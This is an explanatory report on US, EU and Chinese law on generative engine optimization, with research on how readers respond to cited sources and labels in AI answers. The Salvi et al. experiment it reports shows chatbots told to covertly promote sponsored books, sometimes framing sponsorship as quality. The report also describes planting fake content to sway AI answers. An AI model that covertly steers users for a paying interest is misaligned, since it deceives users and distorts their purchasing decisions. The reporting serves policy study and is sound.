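The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US advertising regulator, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center, sets out the test for deception that the FTC adopted in 1983 in its comments to the agency. Under that test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

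The company's motive doesn't matter, a principle Sayyed (2026) calls well settled in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. This makes the legal test easier to apply than Google's spam rules, which depend on purpose. The FTC would have to show that the payroll vendor's list misleads people about something they care about, but not that the vendor wrote it for ChatGPT.

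So GEO isn't deceptive in itself. Adding accurate prices and clearer headings doesn't mislead anyone, but an invented customer satisfaction score makes the page deceptive, whether the vendor wrote it for an AI assistant, for Google or for a printed brochure.

Silence is harder to judge. Leaving out a fact can deceive people when the rest of the message leads them to assume the opposite, as when a page headed "independent reviews" doesn't say that a manufacturer runs it. But in *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about a fuel hazard in tractors, the FTC declined to treat pure silence as deception, since consumers may hold countless mistaken beliefs that a seller never encouraged. It instead found the company's silence unfair under a separate test. An assistant that links to the payroll list without comment is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that introduces it as "an independent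 comparison".

The FTC also applies Section 5 when the misled buyer is a small business. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case against Air AI, which allegedly misled entrepreneurs and small firms about what they would earn with its products. Section 5 would also protect the owner of the ten-person firm who asks about payroll software.

### What publishers have to disclose

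The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to recommendations. If someone who recommends a product has a material connection to the seller, the audience must be told about it clearly, unless they would already expect it. A material connection is a tie that could affect how much weight people give the recommendation, such as payment, free products, a job or a family relationship. The Guides are not binding law, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case.

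Two examples in the Guides closely resemble the lists that GEO consultants recommend. In one, a trampoline manufacturer runs a seemingly independent site that reviews its own trampolines and its competitors'. The FTC considers this deceptive. In the other, a website ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher rankings. Disclosing the payments would not be enough, because they determine the order. If the site earns commissions on sales but doesn't sell rankings, it should disclose the commissions clearly.

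In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, sold higher rankings and ratings to lenders while telling readers that payment did not affect them. The FTC also alleged that employees, relatives and friends had written most of the positive reviews of LendEDU on another site. LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle. The case concerned a publisher that took money from the companies it ranked, so it doesn't directly establish what a seller must disclose when it ranks itself.

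In a 2015 policy statement on ads that look like editorial content, the FTC explained that an ad is deceptive if its format leads people to think it comes from someone other than the advertiser, even if every product claim in it is true. If the payroll vendor paid a business newspaper to publish its list as an ordinary article, both the vendor and the newspaper could be liable.

In a guide published alongside that statement, the FTC advised businesses that links and extracts meant to appear in unpaid search results should themselves disclose that the content is advertising, because people may see them before they see any notice on the page. An AI model may rewrite the extract and drop that disclosure. The FTC wrote this advice about seven years before ChatGPT existed, and it has not settled how far an advertiser's responsibility extends when a model does the rewriting.

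### The rule on company-controlled review sites

In 2024 the FTC turned part of this guidance into a binding rule on reviews and testimonials. The most relevant section, *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), prohibits a business from materially misrepresenting, "expressly or by implication," that a website it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category that includes its own products. The section doesn't cover consumer reviews. According to the FTC's questions and answers on the rule, it is the only section that applies to endorsements by businesses and other organizations. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on companies that knowingly break the rule. The Endorsement Guides alone would not allow such penalties.

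*Dissecting the New FTC Final Rule That Regulates Fake Reviews and More* quotes a description of this section's targets as marketers who set up "purportedly independent" websites to review or endorse their own products. A self-promotional list on a seller's own blog is different because the seller's name is at the top of the page. It could still break the rule, depending on its other claims. "Ten payroll products compared, including ours" probably doesn't imply independence, but "Our experts' unbiased ranking" might, even under the seller's logo.

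The FTC has begun to enforce the rule, though gently so far. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes as its first public enforcement action under the rule. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) covers company-controlled review sites and says that one claiming to rate or rank a type of product, for example, owes readers a clear disclosure. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) notes that the FTC did not name the recipients. A warning letter is not a finding that a company broke the law, and these letters don't show that any of the ten had published a list ranking itself first.

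Competitors can sue as well. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a supplement maker alleged that a supposedly independent guide to supplements secretly favored a rival that had rewarded the guide's author with speaking fees. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it, finding that such a guide could count as advertising under federal false advertising law. A payroll company ranked ninth on a site that a rival secretly owned could try a similar suit, and unlike the FTC, it would have a direct financial reason to investigate who owned the site.

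### When is the GEO agency responsible?

Under the Endorsement Guides, advertising agencies, public relations firms and reputation management companies may be liable if they spread claims that they know or should know are deceptive, or if they hire and direct endorsers who hide a material connection. The Guides don't name GEO firms, but they also cover "similar intermediaries".

Courts have extended liability beyond agencies that write the content themselves. LeadClick ran a network of online marketers, some of whom promoted a weight-loss product on fake news sites with invented testimonials. The marketers had made the sites, but in 2016 a federal appeals court held LeadClick liable because it knew about the deception and had the authority to control it. A GEO firm that pays subcontractors to post as satisfied customers would have trouble distinguishing itself from LeadClick.

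The 2024 rule also bans creating or selling fake consumer testimonials. The ban seems to cover a planted forum post such as "I switched to this payroll app last year and love it", if the person never used the app. Adding "paid post" wouldn't fix the problem, since the experience would still be invented.

Companies that only sell writing tools have more protection than they did in 2024. That year the FTC charged Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate consumer reviews in bulk, with giving users the means to deceive, and Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. On the day it sent the warning letters, the FTC reopened the case and set aside the resulting order, a step that DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. DiResta reports that the FTC did so because the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr made deceptive material itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive,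 or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use it to break the law.

The same reasoning would presumably protect a tool that rewrites pages for AI visibility, even when a customer uses it to add made-up statistics, but it would not protect an agency that writes the statistics and chooses where to publish them. The vendor that sold the Fudan team its $14 posts was that kind of agency, though it operated in China.

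None of these duties applies to GEO itself. US advertising law does not require an agency to disclose that it was paid to restructure a client's help pages so that assistants can quote them accurately.

### Why the search engine letters stop at payment

The closest US guidance for AI assistants is two sets of letters that FTC staff sent to search engines. The first, in June 2002, followed a complaint by the consumer group Commercial Alert that several search engines were mixing paid results with ordinary ones. The staff distinguished paid placement, in which a website pays for a higher position, from paid inclusion, in which it pays to be in the index with no promise about its rank. They advised search engines to label paid placement clearly and to explain how they used paid inclusion.

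In June 2013 the staff wrote again because ads had become harder to tell apart from other results. They sent letters to general search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to specialized ones for shopping, travel and local businesses. The staff reasoned that people expect ordinary results to reflect relevance, not payment. They also applied the principle to newer formats, so that a voice assistant reading out restaurants in response to a question, for example, should identify the paid ones aloud.

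The principle therefore still applies when an AI company replaces a list of links with a paragraph. If the payroll vendor paid the AI company to cite its list or name its product, the AI company should clearly mark the paid part of the answer. A separate ad below the answer also needs a label, but that label wouldn't reveal a payment that had changed the answer itself.

Paying a GEO firm is different, because the company behind the assistant receives none of the money. Readers are still right to believe that the assistant's citations are not for sale.

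Under the letters, the duty to disclose applies to payments that the search engine receives and can easily identify. Readers could reasonably object that other spending influences the answer too, but a duty to disclose all spending that helps a page rank would cover ordinary SEO, a copywriter's fee and the cost of a faster server. The letters are only staff advice about how Section 5 applies, so a company that ignored them would break the law only if its results deceived people.

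### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering AI answers

Section 5 could apply to an assistant's choice of sources even if no one paid to be cited, provided the company behind the assistant misled users about how it chooses them. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that takes a step in this direction. The proposal addresses a different problem, AI companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the statement the previous December as part of an effort against state AI laws, and the commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the proposal.

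The argument is that AI companies market their products as trying to give the best answer they can, so users reasonably expect that. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC concludes that companies which "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive consumers. The FTC's examples are mostly political, such as changing answers to promote "equity" or to comply with Colorado's AI law, but Inside Privacy (2026) describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives". If a company secretly trained its assistant to favor a business partner's payroll software, the theory would apply at least as well as it does to the FTC's own examples, because a commercial tie is easier to prove than an ideological one.

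A company can avoid deception with a disclosure to users. As summarized in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure would have to make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect. DiResta adds that the disclosure must be conspicuous enough to change those expectations, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

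The proposal covers only steering by the AI company itself, so it excludes most GEO, in which an outsider steers the answer, for example by planting an article for the assistant's search system to find. The FTC distinguishes deliberate design choices from hallucinations, which it treats as technological limits that generally don't raise the same concern. A manipulated search result seems closer to a technological limit, because the company tried to find good sources and failed.

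The company's own claims could change that. DiResta notes that, under the proposal, a company may still deceive people by misrepresenting how likely inaccurate outputs are. A company that knew its shopping answers often repeated planted claims, and advertised them as based on "trusted independent sources", would be at risk under the proposal, as it already would be under the ordinary rules. The FTC applied those rules to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado allegedly advertised the tool as accurate for general writing, although it had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic text. An AI company that promises to filter out optimized pages would likewise need evidence that its filter works on the pages its users see.

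An assistant that quietly gives optimized pages less weight could probably not be accused of undisclosed steering if it does so to find better answers, since users expect this of a search system. The proposal accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that this often matches what people expect. The risk would be greater if a company discounted a page for another reason, such as that the publisher competes with one of its products.

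The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on July 7 as a "proposed policy statement", with comments due by July 31. DiResta still treated it as a proposal on August 19, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. Policy statements are also normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026).

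### Objections to the proposal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth." Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that developers choose what a model reads in training and which answers to reward, so there is no neutral version from which the FTC could measure distortion. The three groups regard those choices as protected speech and compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers to carry a prominent disclaimer if the government thinks they put ideology before accuracy.

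ICLE reaches a similar conclusion from a more market-oriented starting point. It argues that answers from AI systems deserve at least as much constitutional protection as search results, which some US courts have treated as opinions or editorial judgments. It also doubts that anyone has been deceived, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warn users that answers may be wrong, and several tell them to check. Users who dislike an assistant's answers can switch to another.

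Both of ICLE's points about consumers are less convincing when the sources are commercial. A warning that answers may contain errors doesn't tell the small firm's owner that a payroll vendor wrote the list the recommendation relied on. People also can't abandon an assistant over a problem they can't see, and switching wouldn't help if every assistant cites the same vendor's list.

Sayyed supports parts of the proposal but thinks the FTC has skipped a step. When an implied claim isn't obvious from the wording, the 1983 policy calls for outside evidence, such as surveys, of what consumers understood. The FTC relies on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed regards as puffery, and on a figure that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. That figure may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how the company designed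 the system.

This objection applies equally to citations. Anyone arguing that a bare link implies an independent source would need evidence that readers take it that way. If most people assume that a cited page could belong to anyone, the link doesn't mislead them.

Sayyed would limit the theory to claims that can be checked, such as a claim that a system "consulted identified sources". That limit is sensible and would allow cases about citations. A court can establish whether an assistant used the page it cites, or whether the page's owner sells the recommended product, without deciding which payroll software is best.

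### Could the government compel a disclosure?

The First Amendment would limit what Congress or the FTC could require assistants to disclose about their sources. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that some AI disclosures might pass this test, such as standardized fact sheets about models and perhaps the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its assistant. Publishing a prompt that already exists wouldn't force the company to take a position on anything contested. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

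They object to disclosures that would make a company pass judgment on itself, and that objection matters for labels on sources. "The publisher of this list sells the product it ranks first" is a fact that anyone can verify. "This page was optimized for AI" often depends on a detector's score or a guess about the author's purpose, and the publisher may dispute it. A law requiring the first notice would therefore have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge than one requiring the second. Neither outcome is certain, since courts have yet to settle how *Zauderer* applies to AI, as the three groups acknowledge.

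The First Amendment limits only the government, so a company behind an assistant can choose to add either notice, as long as the notice isn't false or defamatory.

### European Union

EU consumer law reaches similar results through more specific rules. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair. One entry bans editorial content that promotes a product when a trader paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make that clear. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the payment need not be money. Another entry bans traders from posing as consumers, and a third bans fake consumer reviews and endorsements. The directive's definition of a trader includes anyone who acts on a trader's behalf, so these rules also apply to a GEO agency working for a client.

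Since May 2022 the blacklist has also covered paid ranking. Anyone who provides search results to consumers must clearly disclose ads and any "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". A fee to a GEO firm could fit those words, since the client pays to rank higher. But the recitals, which explain the amending directive's purpose, refer to traders who pay the search provider directly or indirectly. An indirect payment might be an extra obligation that a seller accepts toward the provider in return for a better position. On that reading the EU rule, like the FTC's letters, covers only payments to the search provider. That limit also makes practical sense, because a provider can't disclose payments it doesn't know about.

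EU law goes further than US law by requiring search services to explain how they rank results. Under a 2019 regulation on fairness for business users, search engines must publish the main factors that determine ranking and their relative importance. They must also say whether they take a website's design into account and, if payment can affect ranking, explain how. Services that let consumers search for products from different sellers have a similar duty under the consumer directive.

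These are general explanations, not labels on individual results. Still, if an assistant counted as a search engine and heavily discounted pages that looked optimized for AI citation, it might have to list this among its main ranking factors. It wouldn't have to publish the details, because the regulation exempts information that would probably help people manipulate the results and so harm consumers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, so the duty may not last.

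The regulation defines a search engine as a service that searches in principle all websites and returns results "in any format". An assistant seems to meet this definition, at least when it searches the open web. An answer from the model's memory is harder to classify.

### China

China's rules also focus on payment and disguise. Its advertising law requires ads to be recognizable as ads. The internet advertising rules that took effect in May 2023 require the label "advertisement" on results whose rank somebody paid for, and on reviews or personal experiences that promote a product and include a link to buy it. China's unfair competition law bars businesses from organizing fake reviews to help others advertise falsely, which gives regulators an obvious basis for action against agencies that plant false recommendations.

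None of these rules was written for GEO. The best-known Chinese intervention, the March 2026 consumer-rights show, was a state broadcaster's investigation, not a legal decision. It is unclear whether regulators have since penalized any GEO company.

### The payroll list

Under US law, who must tell the owner of the small firm about the vendor's interest depends on how the list was made and placed:

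| What happened | Who has to disclose | What they have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor published the list under its own name and didn't claim to be independent | Probably nobody | The page already shows whose list it is |
| The vendor published it on a site that looks independent | The vendor, and possibly an agency that knew | That the vendor controls the site |
| The vendor paid a newspaper to run it as an article | The vendor and the newspaper | That the article is advertising |
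| A review site wrote it and earns commissions | The review site | The commissions |
| The vendor paid the assistant to cite it | The company behind the assistant | The payment |
| The assistant cited it without payment | No established duty | |

In the original example, the vendor ranked its own product first on its own site and nobody paid the assistant, so the first and last rows apply. If the vendor's claims are accurate and it didn't call the ranking independent, everyone has probably complied with US law. The firm's owner may still read a recommendation without learning that it came from a seller.

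The result in Europe is much the same, but for different reasons. The consumer directive doesn't protect the owner, who is buying software for a business. But a separate directive covers advertising between businesses, and the list counts as comparative advertising under it because it names competitors. The vendor must therefore compare the products objectively, on features that matter and that buyers can verify. The EU's e-commerce rules also require commercial messages to be recognizable as commercial and to show who is behind them. A logo on the vendor's page probably meets that requirement. The assistant has no such duty to compare objectively. In a 2025 case about the German comparison site Check24, the Court of Justice held that a comparison service isn't engaged in comparative advertising if it doesn't compete with the companies it rates.

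Courts and regulators still seem not to have answered several questions about the example, including whether a notice on the vendor's page is enough if the vendor wrote the page for assistants to summarize. Regulators judge an ad by the impression it makes on its audience, and the audience here may see only the assistant's answer. The FTC's advice on search extracts suggests that the vendor should identify itself in text that a system is likely to extract, such as "We make the first product on this list." But a model might omit even that sentence, and it would be harsh to hold the vendor responsible for the omission.

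It is also unsettled whether an assistant makes its own claim when it cites a source. If it tells the owner that "independent reviewers recommend" the vendor's product, that is a false statement about a checkable fact, and a warning elsewhere that answers may contain errors might not excuse it. The FTC has not brought such a case, and it would first have to show that the company was responsible for a sentence its model generated. A complaint would be much weaker if the assistant had only provided a link.

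The company might then argue that the claim came from someone else. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects US online services from liability for information that other people provide. It is unsettled whether that protection covers an AI answer that rewrites such information, though Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that it does not cover content an AI generates. The Munich ruling on AI Overviews doesn't settle the question for the payroll list either, because the assistant would be repeating what the page really says and leaving out who wrote it.

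## Do readers notice and use labels on sources?

Readers rarely open the pages an assistant cites, so a notice on the publisher's page reaches few of them. A label inside the answer is more likely to be seen. In experiments, such labels can lower trust, but many people overlook them, and many of those who see one follow the recommendation anyway. Nobody seems to have tested a note that a cited page was optimized for AI, or that its publisher profits from the claim, so the evidence comes from related cases.

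### How often do people open a cited page?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

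The 1% is a share of visits, so the share of people who ever click could be higher. Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. It probably missed some clicks as a result, but hardly enough to make clicking common.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the form of the query and each person's habits, since people may click less on the kinds of search that produce summaries. The gap in clicks on ordinary results remained. A field experiment described in ProMarket gives causal evidence. In early 2026, the researchers recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a random group. When an overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8%,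 and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%.

People's accounts of their own habits differ from Pew's click data. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, and only 39 said they never verify a chatbot's answers. The two findings can both be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes verify. Also, the most common method was to look for more information elsewhere online, which Pew wouldn't have counted as a click on a cited source.

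People can read a label in the answer without clicking, so low click rates don't show that they would ignore one. But Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not display any of an overview's sources until the user taps "Show more". A label attached to a source's link would be hidden until then too.

### Links raise trust, even bad ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, mostly about public policy. They varied how the answers looked but kept the text the same. Answers with links scored very slightly higher on a seven-point trust scale than those without (by 0.091 points). Replacing one link per answer with a broken or irrelevant one hardly changed trust (a drop of 0.021 points, not statistically significant), but changing only one link was a mild test.

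In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and attached zero, one or five citations to the answers. Some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones but, according to the researchers, still more than answers with none.

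Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its address for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and they trusted those answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. People who do check seem to benefit. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with clickable sources. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the paper, participants who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong ones.

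So the link to the payroll list probably makes the assistant's advice look a little better supported, whether or not the firm's owner checks whose list it is.

Marks inside the text had a larger effect than links. Li and Aral also colored some statements green if Google had found similar content elsewhere, or orange if it had found conflicting content or none. This highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.338 points below answers with both colors. Readers evidently notice marks they don't have to click. A note about a cited seller might lower trust in the same way, but Li and Aral measured trust in the whole answer, so their results can't show whether readers would doubt only the seller's claims.

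Readers also tend to believe a label whether or not it is right. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day. Many answers also had a randomly chosen label indicating high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong answers respectively. The label therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, and a low-confidence label lowered ratings of both right and wrong answers.

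This should worry anyone who wants to use a detector to label pages. The labels would be wrong fairly often, and readers would probably lose as much trust in a wrongly labeled honest publisher as in a dishonest one.

The indicators stopped having an effect once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. We can learn little from this about everyday use, where nobody reveals whether answers are correct. A more useful finding is that eight AI users understood "confidence" in conflicting ways when interviewed. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer. The label "optimized for AI" would probably be at least as ambiguous.

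### Labels on ads inside chatbot answers

The closest case researchers have tested is labels on ads in chatbot answers, which also reveal a commercial interest. These ads can be hard to spot, and many people dislike the idea of them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called such ads unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable.

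In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot to use for several tasks. In some groups, the chatbot worked personalized product mentions into its answers, and 58 people also saw a "sponsored" icon modeled on Google's. About half of those 58 said they had not noticed the icon, and at most four clicked on it. The label still lowered trust in the chatbot, opinions of the products and willingness to follow the chatbot's suggestions.

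When no icon marked the ads, people rated GPT-4o as more credible with ads than without them, perhaps because some mistook the ad links for references. The groups had only about 30 people each, and the models are old, so the exact figures matter less than that mistake. A link to a seller's list could also make an answer seem more credible than it should.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book that they expected to receive. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

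| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

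The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The warning and labels together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the true change could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, judging by the published standard errors. Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of about 10 points. They also tested the labeled version two to three weeks after the unlabeled one, with different participants.

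The low detection score in the labeled group is also hard to interpret because the survey asked about bias, and some people may have seen the labels without thinking the chatbot's advice was biased. Salvi and colleagues favor a similar interpretation. When they later explained the experiment and let people swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept the book fell by 5 points in the labeled group, about as much as in the unlabeled groups. People apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

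The experiment is an imperfect guide to optimized sources because the chatbot was instructed to sell. An assistant that cites the payroll list has not been told to favor the vendor. It is closer to the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, which had little influence for a label to remove.

However, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had hedged about the other books or described them flatly, and this pattern may carry over. A payroll vendor can describe its nine rivals the same way, and an assistant that summarizes the vendor's page may repeat the contrast. A reader who sees a note disclosing the vendor's interest would still know too little about the rivals.

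A label can also change how people judge identical words. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgments comparing answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. People preferred the ad late in the answer when it had no label, but after the end of the answer when it was labeled "Sponsored". The judges knew there was an ad, so the results don't show how many ordinary readers would notice one. Also, an assistant can place an ad after its answer, but it can't separate a source's claims this way because they are part of the answer.

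### Older research on labels

Studies from before AI answers help explain why people miss labels or fail to act on them. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans studied native advertising, or ads that look like ordinary articles. Only 17 of 242 adults recognized such an article as advertising, although every version had a disclosure. A second experiment tracked eye movements and found that 90% of participants looked at a disclosure in the middle of the article, but only 40% at one at the top. People who recognized the ad generally judged it more harshly.

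Readers therefore have to see a label and understand what it implies about the text, and the same would be true of a note in an AI answer. The note would be harder to apply, though, because an assistant's answer may combine the payroll vendor's claims with material from five other sites, whereas the whole native article was an ad. The reader would have to work out which sentences to doubt.

Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested labels on publishers in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022). They randomly encouraged some Americans to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that displays reliability ratings next to links in search results and social media feeds. The study combined surveys of 3,337 people with browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much news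 people read from unreliable sites, though the heaviest readers of such sites may have improved their news diets.

NewsGuard's ratings are the closest older equivalent of a label on a citation, since they apply to the publisher and not the individual story. But the evidence on them may be too pessimistic a guide to how readers would use citation labels. People often have firm opinions about the news sites they visit, whereas someone running a ten-person firm may never have heard of the payroll vendor. One line about who owns the site could tell them something new.

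### What readers infer when there is no label

Labels on some sources can make readers trust the others more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 5,271 people to judge the accuracy of headlines, and showed some participants warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that had them. But participants who saw warnings rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than participants who saw no warnings did.

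A formal model shows that if someone is checking headlines, readers can reasonably treat the absence of a warning as some evidence that a headline passed.

The same reasoning applies to citations. Suppose an assistant cites 100 pages, 30 of them from interested sources. Twenty of those are on sellers' own websites, which a check of ownership would find. The other ten are articles that companies paid to place elsewhere, which the check would miss. Once the assistant labels the 20, ten of the 80 unlabeled pages (12.5%) have a hidden interest, compared with 30% of all the pages. Readers would therefore be right to trust an unlabeled page more on average. But they would also trust the ten placed articles more, and a reader who took a missing label as proof of independence would be wrong about one unlabeled page in eight.

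Companies would then have a reason to shift spending from their own lists to placed articles. The Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped similarly moved away from ranked lists after CCTV exposed them.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share. The implied truth effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. An assistant would struggle to copy this remedy, because confirming that nobody paid for an article is much harder than finding out who owns a website. But the implied truth effect might be weaker in AI answers, since readers who overlook labels can't draw conclusions from missing ones.

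### Can disclosure make advice worse?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins, with help from advisers who could examine the jars more closely. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, the values they suggested averaged about $16. When they earned more for high guesses, the average rose to about $20. When the guessers also learned about this incentive, the average rose to about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and disclosure left them worse off.

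Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

A payroll vendor that knew assistants would label its list could react in the first way and make bolder claims to compensate. This would be risky, because human visitors, competitors and regulators can read the same page. Feeling free to mislead may matter less for a company that writes one page for everybody than for an adviser with a single client.

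Salvi and colleagues' chatbot study is a partial test of labels with AI advisers. The chatbots used almost the same sales tactics with labels as without them, so there was no sign that they sold harder to offset the disclosure. But they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of a note on a citation would not be complicated. Researchers could ask people who buy software for small firms to choose a payroll product, with money at stake, using an assistant whose answer cites the vendor's list. They would randomly give each person one of four versions:

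- an answer with no note;
- a note that the list's publisher sells the product in first place;
- a note that the page appears to have been optimized for AI answers;
- an equally prominent but neutral note, such as the date of the page's last update.

The neutral version would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of any extra mark on the page.

For half the people in each group, the vendor's product should be the best choice for the firm, and for the other half a rival's should be clearly better. Researchers could then measure whether a note improves decisions or merely puts people off the vendor:

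benefit = fall in choices of the vendor's product when it is worse − fall when it is best

If a note made readers 10 points less likely to choose the vendor's product in both cases, it would have no benefit, because readers would be more suspicious but no better at choosing.

Participants should also say who they think published the list. Responses from the group that sees no note would show what people assume about a bare link. The legal argument that such a link misleads people currently lacks that evidence. Asking participants to rate the other sources in the AI's answer would show whether a note on one source makes the rest seem more trustworthy.

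The experiment would need about 1,170 people per group, nearly three times as many as Salvi and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as the one in the e-book study, from 61.2% to 55.5%. Detecting a benefit of the same size would take about four times as many people in total, because that means comparing two such changes. A company whose assistant has millions of users could easily find that many. But Li and Aral, who say that only search engines can run such experiments on live products, think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

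## Should an assistant give optimized sources less weight?

Many readers overlook labels, so an assistant might protect them better by giving doubtful sources less weight in its search or its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their rules for Claude and ChatGPT. These cover planted content and paid ads but offer little guidance on an ordinary commercial page like the payroll vendor's list.

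### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

Anthropic's most direct response to GEO is a restriction on its own customers. Its *Usage Policy* bars them from using Claude to plant content that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence" in sources that search engines or AI systems draw on. The policy's example is a network of sites that pose as unaffiliated while supporting the same claims. Related rules ban fake reviews and the sale of deceptive campaigns as a service. Southern (2026) covered the change on October 9 in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists November 12 as the policy's effective date.

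The rule prohibits deception about who is behind a page, so it doesn't restrict most GEO. The payroll vendor could use Claude to write its list and publish it on its own blog, but a GEO firm could not use Claude to write a dozen posts praising the vendor as if they came from unconnected people. The firm could switch to another company's model, though, and the rule doesn't cover what Claude should do when a search turns up such a post.

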